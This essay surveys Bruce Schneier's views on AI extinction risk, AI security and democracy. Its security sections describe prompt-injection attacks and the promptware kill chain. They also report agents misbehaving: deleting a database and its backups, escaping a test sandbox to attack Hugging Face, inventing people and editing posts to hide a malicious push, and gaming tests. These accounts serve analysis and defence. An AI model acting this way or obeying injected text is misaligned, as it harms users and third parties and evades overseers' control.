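# Bruce Schneier on AI security, AI and democracy, and public AI

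## Who Bruce Schneier is and where he stands on extinction risk

Bruce Schneier, born in 1963, is an American cryptographer and security writer who now devotes much of his attention to artificial intelligence. He considers AI a serious danger and wants governments to regulate the companies that build it, but he does not believe it threatens to wipe out humanity. His record on that point looks contradictory, because he signed a public statement about extinction from AI in 2023 and endorsed the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025.

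### Career

Schneier made his name with *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook on codes and ciphers, and helped design the cipher Twofish, a finalist for a new US encryption standard. In 1999 he founded Counterpane Internet Security, which monitored its customers' networks for intrusions. The British telecoms group BT bought it in 2006. His later books are more about institutions than mathematics. They include *Click Here to Kill Everybody* (2018), on internet-connected machines; *A Hacker's Mind*, on bending rules; and *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), which he wrote with the data scientist Nathan Sanders.

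More than 250,000 people read his blog, *Schneier on Security*, and his monthly newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, according to the *About Bruce Schneier* page on his website. He has testified before Congress and sits on the board of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

Schneier signed the August 2026 issue of *Crypto-Gram* as a fellow and lecturer at the Harvard Kennedy School, where he teaches public policy. The Munk School of Global Affairs & Public Policy in Toronto lists him as an adjunct professor, though the biography on its page predates *Rewiring Democracy*. He is also listed as Chief of Security Architecture at Inrupt, a company co-founded by the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee. Inrupt sells products based on Solid, an open standard for keeping personal data in stores that the data's owner controls. Schneier wrote in a May 2025 blog post that he joined because he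 thought Solid could do for personal data what HTML did for published information. He added that AI agents, meaning language models that use tools such as email or a web browser to complete a task, need decentralized data. Both he and Inrupt have a commercial interest in that claim.

### The security mindset

The idea of Schneier's that AI safety writers borrowed most directly appears in *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*, a March 2008 essay for *Wired*. In it, Schneier describes opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card to fill in with an address so that the company could mail some. The friend was surprised that ants came by mail, while Schneier noticed that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone he named.

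He told a similar story in the blog version of *The Security Mindset*, about SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. He thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and then calling the police. He wrote that engineers ask how to make a thing work, while the security mindset means "thinking about how things can be made to fail". People with this mindset don't have to exploit the flaws they find, but those who lack it tend not to see them.

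The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about smarter-than-human AI, applied the phrase to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is a fictional dialogue in which a computer security professional tries to persuade a philanthropist that security deserves to be its own subject. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article from an online reference work on alignment, opens with Schneier's sentence and explains why the phrase applies to AI. Security engineers defend against intelligent opponents who search for any flaw. Designers of very capable AI face a similar problem because the system may find ways to meet its objective that nobody foresaw.

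The analogy is limited because burglars are known to exist and can be counted, while people still dispute whether a highly capable AI would work against its designers. The security mindset can help a designer decide what to check for, but it can't establish how likely the disaster is, so Schneier could reject the conclusion even though he supplied the motto.

He has since applied the same habit to rules of every kind. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, Schneier (2026) defined a hack as "something that a system permits, but is unanticipated and unwanted by the designers". In his everyday example, the tax code, the vulnerabilities are loopholes, the exploits are avoidance strategies, and the hackers are accountants and attorneys. A taxpayer who uses a loophole breaks no rule but still defeats the purpose of the law. Schneier concedes that the definition is subjective, since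 it depends on what the designers intended. The definition allows him to describe AI doing great damage without malice or superhuman intelligence.

### The 2023 statement

Bruce Schneier signed the one-sentence statement on AI risk that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published on May 30, 2023. It called for making "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The many other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

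Two days later, Schneier qualified his signature in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, a post of June 1, 2023: "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had read the statement as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, a risk to take seriously without panic, and he thought that spending as much effort on it as on future pandemics was a very low bar. A month earlier he had given a talk about humanity's power outgrowing its systems of government, and he had that argument in mind when he agreed to sign. He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" and decided to avoid group statements.

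His reading is understandable, since most pandemics and many imaginable nuclear wars would leave survivors, but it is hard to reconcile with the organizers' purpose. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented the signatures as establishing that extinction from future AI is one of the world's most important problems. His signature is not evidence for that claim, and it shows how little a one-sentence statement reveals about what its signatories believe.

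One of the reasons the post gives for his doubt comes from the philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan. They had argued that most signatories themselves thought runaway AI was some way off and would require a scientific advance that nobody could yet anticipate. If so, they reasoned, the more urgent harms of existing systems deserve more weight, since these systems already hurt particular groups of people, will worsen inequality, and give governments and corporations new ways to undermine freedom. Schneier agreed with both points. But this argument is about what to work on first, and it could be right even if extinction is possible later.

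He also quoted his book *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, which called fear of AI "a mirror of our own society" more than a sign of things to come. The book argues that AI combines older technologies, such as automation and machine learning algorithms, whose security risks are already with us. He worried about driverless cars and robot soldiers, but most of the risks of driverless cars already exist in internet-connected cars with human drivers, and autonomous weapons already pose most of the same problems as robot soldiers. This argument works well for machines that resemble their predecessors, but less well for a system that can do things no earlier machine could.

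His remaining reason is that people would see new security risks coming long before they arrived. He drew this conclusion from a joke by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had said that before any malevolent superintelligence there would be somewhat less intelligent and less belligerent machines, and before those some merely annoying ones. A few months earlier, Schneier had sounded much less sure that anyone could foresee advances in AI. In *Prepare for AI Hackers* (*Harvard Magazine*, 2023), he called AI progress "discontinuous" and gave the example of Go: most experts thought a machine would never master the game, until DeepMind's program beat the best player in the world. The two remarks are compatible, since a leap in skill at one game is much smaller than a leap to world-ending power. Still, anyone who expects unpredictable jumps in ability has less reason to expect a long series of visible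 warnings.

In 2023 Schneier rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, along with the panic that the word encourages, but he still took catastrophe seriously. In the same post, he says we should worry about AI and robots that act directly on the physical world, and about "class breaks", his term for flaws that let an attacker defeat every system of a given type at once.

### Three factions

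That September, Schneier and Sanders framed the disagreement as political in the *New York Times*. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) sorts the people arguing about AI into doomsayers, reformers and warriors.

They counted Hinton and Bengio among the doomsayers, who fear an ungovernable superintelligence that kills or enslaves everyone. The reformers care about current harms, such as biased policing software, résumé filters that mark women down, and low-paid contractors in Kenya doing traumatic work for OpenAI. The warriors talk about national security and the race with China, some from real concern and others because they stand to make money.

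Schneier and Sanders placed themselves nearest the reformers, whose concerns they called urgent and well documented, but their own focus was on who holds power. They proposed stronger rules on corporations and a publicly run alternative to commercial AI. They also borrowed the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's idea that fear of AI destroying the world is really fear of uncontrolled capitalism.

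Schneier and Sanders criticized the doomsayers harshly. They called the focus on hypothetical existential risks hype and a misguided bet, and pointed out that many of the researchers who issued warnings were still building the technology at full speed. They also brought up the movement's association with people such as the disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, and some of Elon Musk's reported opinions about who should have children. These are reasons to distrust certain people, but they have little bearing on whether anyone could control a machine more capable than its makers. On that question, the essay only repeats Brooks's point about warning time. Schneier and Sanders did write that nobody should dismiss the nightmare scenarios out of hand, and that a civilization can work on more than one problem at a time. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had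 said much the same in May, when he called for action on both immediate harms and extinction, so the two sides were closer on priorities than the essay's labels suggest.

### The 2025 endorsement

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone will die. By the categories of 2023, they are plainly doomsayers. Yet Schneier recommends the book on its publicity page, *All Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He calls it "sober but highly readable", describes the risks of AI as "very real", and writes that skeptics and believers alike need to understand the book's arguments and work toward an AI future that does more good than harm.

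Taken literally, this is consistent with his position in 2023. He had always thought the risks were real, and telling skeptics to understand an argument is different from telling them to accept it. His closing hope even fits poorly with the book's view that building superhuman AI in anything like present conditions has no good outcome.

The blurb's tone does differ from his position in 2023, when he and Sanders dismissed this family of arguments as hype. "Sober" is close to the opposite. He most likely came to respect the argument more without being persuaded by it. Another endorser on the same page, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's joint AI center, wrote that he was skeptical that current AI development would lead to extinction, allowed that this might be a failure of imagination, and recommended the book anyway. Schneier could have stated his own doubt in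 the same way, but he left it out. A reader who sees only the blurb could easily take him for a convert, which is roughly the misunderstanding he had regretted two years before.

The page also includes a reply to the essay's suspicion of motives, from the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price. Whatever the faults in their case, Yudkowsky and Soares are not making a sales pitch, since, as Price notes, they do not come from the AI industry and were writing about the danger before the industry existed in its present form.

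### The case against his view

People who take extinction risk seriously can build much of their case from Schneier's own work. He holds that people never specify a goal completely, and that any capable AI will find the gaps in the rules it works under. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if such a system also became better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, it would pursue something other than what its makers wanted. They say that more resources and less human interference would help it with almost any goal, and that people would lose the resulting contest even if the AI hated no one. A legislature can close a tax loophole after the first accountant finds it, but after extinction nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

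Supporters of this argument also deny that the danger is remote. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI wrote that it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and that its researchers expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops such AI this decade. By September 2026, people at the leading companies were giving similar warnings. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years above 10 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had signed the 2023 statement, called for laboratories and countries to pace development, and wrote that AI might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

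Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment, and an AI that seized the internet would still be a long way from killing everyone. But these warnings weaken the premise Schneier accepted from Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, that even the people sounding the alarm thought runaway AI was far away. Schneier now needs a reason to think that an AI more capable than people, and aimed at the wrong goal, would do only damage that people could recover from. The June 2023 post offers only the expectation of early warning. His critics' argument is also incomplete, because each step from a badly specified goal to the death of everyone could fail, and nobody has a good way to measure how likely that is.

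### Whether he has changed his mind

Schneier's more recent writing shows a change of emphasis but no clear change of conclusion. In *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?* (October 2025), he and Sanders wrote that the way societies build AI into democracy now will determine whether it becomes a tool of oppression or empowerment, which treats the outcome as a matter of human choice. The AI section of his website has a summary of a July 2026 essay by the two that names the concentration of wealth and power as society's greatest risk, which ranks it above extinction. His list of *Published Articles* has about thirty pieces from April to November 2026, and none of their titles mentions extinction, which is weak evidence of the same change in emphasis.

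Schneier has changed his view of what AI might do unasked. When he began writing in 2021 about AI acting as a hacker, he considered the subject mostly science fiction. In the November 2026 essay he writes that it has started to happen, that it requires no further breakthrough, and that AI systems exploiting loopholes on their own initiative may prove more destabilizing than people using AI to do so. He expects damage to social, economic and political systems, and still does not predict human extinction. But in 2023 he had counted on seeing the danger long before it arrived, and he now writes that when an AI hacks a system inadvertently, "we might never know it happened".

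## AI security: attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and AI that exploits loopholes unasked

The November 2026 essay began as Schneier's keynote that August at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. In it, he divided AI hacking into people attacking AI systems, people using AI to attack other systems, and AI systems hacking things on their own without malice. He thinks the last two matter more, although much of his technical writing is about the first.

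### Attacks on AI

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI reads, so that the AI obeys the attacker. The programmer Simon Willison gave it that name in September 2022. Schneier compares it to the American phone system of the 1960s, when anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone could call for free. A plastic whistle from a cereal box made the right tone. AT&T could not stop this kind of fraud by changing its tones or trying to keep them secret, because voices and commands to the switch traveled on the same channel. A redesigned system fixed the problem in the 1980s by sending the commands on a separate channel.

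In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), Schneier argues that large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text to produce their own, have the same flaw. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to deal with their email. The software gives the model the user's request and the text of the messages as one sequence, and nothing in it reliably marks who wrote what. One message tells the assistant to forward the three most interesting recent emails to a stranger, then delete them and the message itself. If the model treats that text as another instruction, it complies, and the user sees nothing unusual in the inbox. Engineers can't simply copy the phone company's solution, since an LLM is useful because the text it reads changes what it does.

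One reader of the essay objected that people can trick human assistants too. Schneier replied that it matters both how often AI assistants make mistakes and whether they make the same kinds as people. Employers have millennia of experience with human mistakes but very little with the new kinds AI makes.

The danger grows when a model can act. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan describe an AI agent with a framework that US Air Force Colonel John Boyd developed for fighter pilots: observe, orient, decide, act, and repeat. An attacker can interfere at every step:

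- An agent observes by reading web pages, emails or sensor data, where an attacker can plant instructions or false readings.
- It orients itself with what it learned in training and what it holds in memory. Someone may have poisoned either one months earlier.
- It decides according to goals and preferences that tampering or bad training can distort, so that it may favor a malicious source.
- It acts through outside tools, and a tool may do something other than what its description promises.

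Boyd wanted pilots to go through the loop faster than their enemies. Speed is little help to an AI agent when an attacker writes the input the agent observes, and a faster loop leaves less time to check that input. A successful attack can also keep affecting the agent after the original message, because the bad instruction stays in the agent's conversation history.

From this, Schneier and Raghavan derive a trilemma in which an agent can be any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three. A fast, smart agent has no time to verify its inputs. A smart, secure agent has to check everything slowly, since Schneier and Raghavan don't trust another AI to do the checking. A fast, secure agent has to be limited in what it can do. For example, a drive-through ordering system might understand only food orders and pass everything else to a manager. The trilemma is a rule of thumb, and they don't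 prove that the tradeoff must be this strict.

Schneier and Raghavan see the underlying problem as integrity, which means that data and computation are correct and nobody has improperly changed them. Security engineers protect the availability of data by keeping copies in many places and its confidentiality with encryption, but they have no equally mature tools for protecting integrity in AI. A checksum can show that an email arrived unaltered, but it can't show whether its contents are deceptive or whether the model understood it properly. An agent can therefore interpret its inputs accurately and still do what an attacker wants, which is why Schneier and Raghavan say that fixing AI's factual errors would not be enough.

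*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), which Schneier co-wrote, argues that prompt injection has grown into a kind of malware, called promptware. It divides an attack into seven stages. The attacker gets text into the system, overcomes the model's safety training, explores what the system can reach, makes the malware persist, sends it new instructions from outside, spreads it to other systems, and finally does the damage, often by stealing data.

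The authors compared 36 studies and real incidents against this scheme. They report at least 21 attacks that went through four or more stages in the abstract, but at least 15 in the introduction. Their table shows 22, with none of the three cases from 2023, seven of the twelve from 2024, and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and early 2026. The introduction's figure matches the last period alone. No attack went through more than five stages.

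These numbers are evidence that complex attacks on commercial products are possible, but they don't measure how common such attacks are. The cases were chosen for their prominence, and many were demonstrations by researchers rather than crimes. In one of the few cases with a direct financial loss, a user persuaded an AI agent to release $47,000 in cryptocurrency.

Schneier's statements vary on whether prompt injection can be solved. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (January 2026), he and Raghavan call it "an unsolvable problem", but in the next paragraph they write that nobody knows whether an LLM that takes commands and untrusted text through the same channel could ever be immune. In July, in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) said that AIs had become "much better at resisting prompt injection attacks", though they gave no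 figures. The defensible claim is that developers can block known attacks but can't guarantee that the next one will fail. Better resistance doesn't remove that problem, because an attacker can keep trying.

The best argument against calling prompt injection "unsolvable" is CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. One model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the email and extracts the address. Ordinary software then runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. Since the address came from an email that an attacker might have written, the software checks it against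 the user's security rules before sending anything, and may ask the user for approval.

The DeepMind researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday office tasks while attackers try to hijack them. The revised version of their paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, reports that CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. That is a smaller drop than "pick two of three" suggests. Schneier welcomed the design as an important advance on his blog that April.

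CaMeL has other drawbacks. Somebody has to write and maintain the security rules, and people who face constant requests for approval start to approve everything. CaMeL limits what an attacker can do after fooling a model, but the second model can still be fooled, so a malicious email could produce a misleading summary. "Unsolvable" may therefore be right about today's models on their own, but it is too strong for the systems engineers can build around them. The promptware paper supports this reading, since it classes separating instructions from data as a way to prevent attacks, though one that takes a lot of engineering and makes systems much less convenient to use.

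### Attacks with AI

Schneier helped measure how well LLMs can write phishing emails, which try to trick readers into clicking a link. This was one of the first criminal uses people expected of LLMs. In a 2024 experiment led by the security researcher Fredrik Heiding, 101 participants each received one of four kinds of phishing email. Of those sent generic emails, 12 percent clicked. The rate was 54 percent for emails that human experts wrote for each person, and also for emails from an AI system that researched its targets online and worked without human help. With some human assistance, the AI reached 56 percent. The groups were too small for the two-point difference to mean anything, and the models are now badly out of date. But the experiment showed that AI could already match skilled human work with a fraction of the labor.

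According to a summary on the news site Ainauten, Schneier argues in his 2026 essay *Once, cyber-attacks required great skill. AI is changing that* that AI separates ability from expertise. Breaking into a network used to take years of learning, which kept the number of capable attackers small, but now someone without that knowledge can cause serious harm with an AI's help. In the DEF CON keynote, he said that AIs find and exploit flaws in computer code largely on their own, and that they are improving "scarily fast".

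Schneier has long been more hopeful about the distant future. In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021) and *A Hacker's Mind* (2023), he expected that AI able to find software flaws would eventually favor defenders, because a company could run it on its own products and fix the flaws before release. He expected a dangerous period before then, while the world still depends on old code that nobody has repaired. His forecast assumes that companies will find and fix the flaws and that customers will install the fixes, so it fits a large software company better than a hospital with equipment nobody has updated in ten years.

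Attackers have begun to use AI in the way Schneier feared. Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance and fraud. Both sources cover only cases that Anthropic caught, so they can't show how many it missed.

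AI companies try to prevent such misuse with classifiers, programs that monitor a session and stop it if it looks like an attack. Anthropic (2026) tested Claude Fable 5's classifiers on records of three break-ins that other Claude models had carried out during security tests. The classifiers flagged more than 40 percent of the steps, and one flag is enough to end a session. Anthropic concluded that it would be very difficult to carry out this kind of attack through Fable. The result is encouraging for models that run on a company's own servers, but classifiers don't protect against someone who downloads another model and runs it without them.

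Schneier is not entirely consistent about which of these dangers is greater. He warned in the keynote about AI that hacks on its own, but in *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior*, a blog post from September 30, Schneier (2026) wrote that he was "much more worried about human hackers enhanced with this technology". The two statements are compatible if he means that criminals are the bigger danger to computer networks now, while unprompted AI hacking could do more damage to society later, but he doesn't say this.

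### AI that exploits loopholes unasked

*When artificial intelligence learns to attack us* (Route Fifty, April 2021) quoted Schneier on a future in which AI systems hack one another, "with humans being little more than collateral damage". He was using "hack" broadly, to include exploiting tax loopholes.

His early evidence came from reward hacking, in which an AI reaches its goal in a way its designers never intended. In a simulated soccer game, an AI learned to kick the ball out of bounds, because the opposing goalkeeper then had to leave the goal open to throw it back in. When a researcher tried to teach a robot vacuum not to bump into things, it learned to drive backward, because it had no sensors on its back to register the bumps.

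These were harmless, but Schneier compares them with the Volkswagen scandal. In 2015 regulators caught the company selling cars whose software detected emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. Engineers had programmed the cheat deliberately, and it went unnoticed for years. Schneier argues that an AI told to maximize performance and pass the test might find the same trick without anyone asking for it, and that its programmers might be pleased with the results.

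In 2026 Schneier began to call this genie behavior, after stories in which a wish comes true in a way the wisher regrets. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Schneier and Raghavan 2026) gives several recent examples. In April, an agent doing a routine job for a company ran into a problem and deleted the company's database and all its backups. Another agent got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations.

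The most serious case Schneier and Raghavan describe occurred in July, when OpenAI tested how well an unreleased model could hack. The company had switched off the model's safety filters and put it in an isolated environment. The model broke out to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, because it had inferred that the test answers were there. They point out that a filter for malicious requests would not have helped, because nobody had made a malicious request.

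That month, in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) proposed measuring the problem as the gap between what a user asked an AI to do and what it did. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, a measure of economic inequality. The coefficient covers two kinds of failure. A "Dionysus" genie, named for the god who granted King Midas his golden touch, misreads the request, for example by changing the user's phone number when asked to stop spam calls. A "golem" genie does what the user wanted but harms others in the process, such as by hacking an airline to book a flight. The coefficient excludes plain errors. It also excludes prompt injection, because an attacker is deceiving the AI.

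The test would put agents in a sealed copy of a real system, with realistic tools and tempting shortcuts that a reasonable person would reject. Some tasks would have no honest solution. Human judges would decide how a reasonable person would have understood each request. The score would depend on an agent's worst behavior and give more weight to more harmful failures. Testers would also have to check that the agent gets its work done, because otherwise a model could earn a perfect score by refusing everything. They would try each model with different harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and controls how freely it may use them) to learn which restrictions work.

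This is still a proposal, with no published scores. The August 2026 newsletter post *The Genie Problem* objected that people have been trying to measure intent since ChatGPT appeared, and that the genie comparison is an incomplete way to think about the problem. Schneier and Raghavan acknowledge earlier work on reward hacking and on agents that use forbidden tools. They want to add a single measure for ordinary agents after release.

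### Bad requests or bad models

Schneier said in the keynote that the flaws behind reward hacking would today come from "bad prompting". He also dislikes headlines about AI "going rogue", because they excuse whoever gave the AI its task, often the company that built it. Two investigations in 2026 make it possible to test how much the request is to blame.

The first came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took actions the testers had not approved against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and after someone publicly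 challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the models' cyber filters. After reading the agents' instructions, which AISI published, Schneier (2026) wrote in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models "didn't break any rules—they found loopholes in the rules". This is well supported, since nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution. But AISI says these problems with the instructions don't fully explain what happened, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. The agents also broke rules outside the prompt. GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some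 of their actions violated its terms of service.

Anthropic's own investigation is harder to fit into his account. It concerned four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, which was false because of a configuration mistake, and were not told which systems they were allowed to attack. In July, the company described the first three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and considered them closer to operational failures. In September it changed its mind, finding that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue.

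Anthropic reached this view partly by rerunning the models from points in the original records and changing the information they were given. If an AI has misunderstood what people want, better information should change its behavior, as it did for Claude Opus 4.7. That model had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and it went ahead much less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorized the attack. Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Its behavior hardly changed when the researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and it stopped only when they gave it unambiguous proof.

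The company also built a simulated exercise that listed the allowed targets but could be solved only by going beyond them. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. But the wording of the request can't explain the gap between models, since they all faced the same kind of task. Training also matters. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, none of the released models Anthropic tested attacked the site, while a model it had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38 percent of runs.

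Schneier is right that no request can list every limit, and that AI companies are responsible for the tests they run. But "bad prompting" is a poor name for what Mythos 5 did. Schneier and Raghavan make a better argument when they write that if an AI betrays the reasonable meaning of an instruction, "that's the AI's misbehavior, not the user's". On that view, a good agent should fill the gaps in a request sensibly, which is close to what Anthropic means by alignment. Schneier stresses that agents fail to do this because they lack human context. But Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 reasoned its way into fixing prices in a business simulation after describing the practice as unethical, so missing context doesn't explain that failure.

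The same research points to a problem for the Genie coefficient. In every run of the simulated exercise in which a Claude model did severe harm, the model had said, correctly, that the environment or the people in it were fake. A benchmark that runs in a sealed copy of the world has to be convincing enough that the agent doesn't conclude it is fake. Otherwise its scores may reflect how an agent behaves when it thinks nothing is at stake, and may not predict what the agent will do with a real bank account.

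## What AI does to democracy

Schneier thinks of democracy, like the tax code, as a system whose rules people can exploit. In *Rewiring Democracy*, he and Sanders argue that AI increases the power of its users, so its effect on democracy depends on who they are and what rules they work under.

### The book's argument

Schneier made the same argument about computers long before ChatGPT. "IT magnifies power," he wrote in *IT for Oppression*, and people who start with more power have more to magnify. In *The Quick vs. the Strong* (2017), he described a contest in which outsiders such as dissidents and criminals adopt a technology faster, while governments and corporations use it to greater effect.

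Schneier and Sanders give examples of both. In 2024 Glenn Cook in Georgia and Shamaine Daniels in Pennsylvania, who were running for Congress against incumbents, used AI to make personalized robocalls and write frequent blog posts. Neither won. AI can also give a new president or governor more control over the government. They usually struggle to impose their will on a large civil service, but can easily change the instructions of an AI model that does the civil servants' work. Ohio has used AI to delete millions of outdated or redundant words from its administrative code. A government with different aims could use the same method to delete protections for workers.

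The book claims that AI "especially benefits those with the most resources" because it lets everyone use their resources more efficiently. *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* (2025), a critical review, quotes this claim. Greater efficiency isn't enough to support it, because a candidate with no speechwriter may gain more from a chatbot than one with a staff of ten. The powerful gain more only if they also have something challengers can't get, such as government databases or control of the models. Schneier's better examples involve advantages like these.

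Schneier and Sanders make four recommendations:

- Reform the AI industry, with more transparency, limits on exploitative uses of data, and public oversight.
- Resist harmful uses in government and politics, such as facial recognition that automates surveillance.
- Use AI responsibly where it helps, for example to translate for people who need public services.
- Renovate democratic institutions that AI can disrupt, such as rules on political advertising that never anticipated deepfakes.

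In a September 2025 interview about the book, Schneier said that the last felt the most urgent.

### Fake citizens and tailored laws

US agencies ask the public to comment on many proposed rules, and fake comments were a problem before language models could write them. The New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality were fake. Many used stock text, which made them easier to spot. In *Bots Are Destroying Political Discourse As We Know It*, a January 2020 essay for *The Atlantic*, Schneier warned that AI would remove this clue by making each comment different. He cited Max Weiss, a Harvard student who had used a text generator to produce about a thousand different comments on a Medicaid proposal. The administrators of the government's website accepted them as genuine.

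Schneier also warned about persona bots, which are fake social media accounts run by AI. He credits the term to the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney. A persona bot posts about its invented daily life, joins groups, and only occasionally mentions politics. One has almost no influence, but thousands could make a fringe opinion look popular. They are hard to detect because no single post looks suspicious. Weiss's experiment is good evidence that machines could already pass as citizens in 2019, but it doesn't show that fake citizens change policy.

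A lobbyist could use AI less visibly to write microlegislation, small legal provisions that serve narrow interests and are easy to miss in a thousand-page bill. The political scientist Amy McKay studied amendments to the 2009 health care bill and found lobbyists' requests written into some of them. In *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, a 2023 essay for *MIT Technology Review*, Sanders and Schneier explained how AI might make this routine. A model would propose many small changes to a bill, estimate what each would be worth to a client, and help plan how to get the best ones passed.

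McKay's research shows that lobbyists already win such provisions, but AI's role is a forecast. AI could also weaken lobbyists. Schneier and Sanders point out that state and local legislators have few staff and have long relied on interest groups for drafting help that an AI tool can now provide. In 2023 a Brazilian city councilor, without asking anyone's permission, used AI to write what they call the first AI-written law to be enacted.

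### From mass surveillance to mass spying

In *AI and Mass Spying* (2023), an essay for *Slate*, Schneier distinguished surveillance, which records where people go and whom they meet, from spying, which captures what they say. Computers made surveillance easy decades ago, since phones and payment cards automatically record people's movements and contacts. Spying still required a person to listen to the recordings and make sense of them. AI can now do that work, so a government could search millions of conversations for a topic or ask who is planning a protest.

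In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney worry most about chilling effects, in which people who expect to be watched censor themselves. Their examples of social progress are same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana, which many people once considered immoral and the law forbade. Opinion changed first and the law followed, but only because some people broke the rules and others saw that little harm came of it. A system that detected and punished every violation would stop such rule-breaking before opinion could change.

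Schneier and Penney conclude that social progress becomes "impossible" to the extent that surveillance chills this behavior. The mechanism is plausible, but they don't measure how strong it is. The civil rights movement succeeded despite FBI wiretaps and informants. They answer that those methods look archaic beside AI. That is true of the technology, but it doesn't establish how much more frightened people would be. They propose banning facial recognition, limiting how long anyone may keep personal data, and breaking up alliances between governments and technology companies.

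### AI inside the US government

Schneier's warnings became more urgent in early 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, gained access to federal computer systems. That February, he and the security executive Davi Ottenheimer wrote in their *Foreign Policy* essay *DOGE as a National Cyberattack* that this might be the most consequential security breach in the government's history. They objected that people with little vetting had access to payment and personnel systems and were bypassing the controls that normally stop one person from doing too much damage.

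Calling DOGE's actions a "cyberattack" is contentious because the president authorized them, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed DOGE to see Social Security records. But the security concern applied whether or not the access was legal. That August, the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, Charles Borges, alleged that DOGE staff had copied a database on more than 300 million people to a poorly supervised cloud server. The agency said it knew of no compromise.

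The book argues that replacing civil servants with AI removes a check on whoever gives the orders, because an official can refuse an unlawful order or tell a journalist about it. DOGE also made this point more concrete.

By April 2026 the US government had listed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI, 70 percent more than in the last year of the Biden administration. *AI Use by the US Government* (2026), by Schneier and Sanders, describes some of the most worrying. One agency hired the data company Palantir to flag grant applications that don't fit the administration's ideology. The Bureau of Prisons is developing a system to predict which new inmates will misbehave. The Department of Energy is testing AI control of nuclear reactors.

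They still write that the government could run any of the programs responsibly, and that objections to the grant system are mostly objections to the policy it enforces. They also defend some uses, including an AI translator for border officers when no interpreter is available. Their main complaint is that the public can't judge the programs, since most entries are only about a sentence long. Only one of the examples that worry them proposes to consult the public. They prefer France's approach, a 2016 law that lets people appeal automated administrative decisions to a human reviewer.

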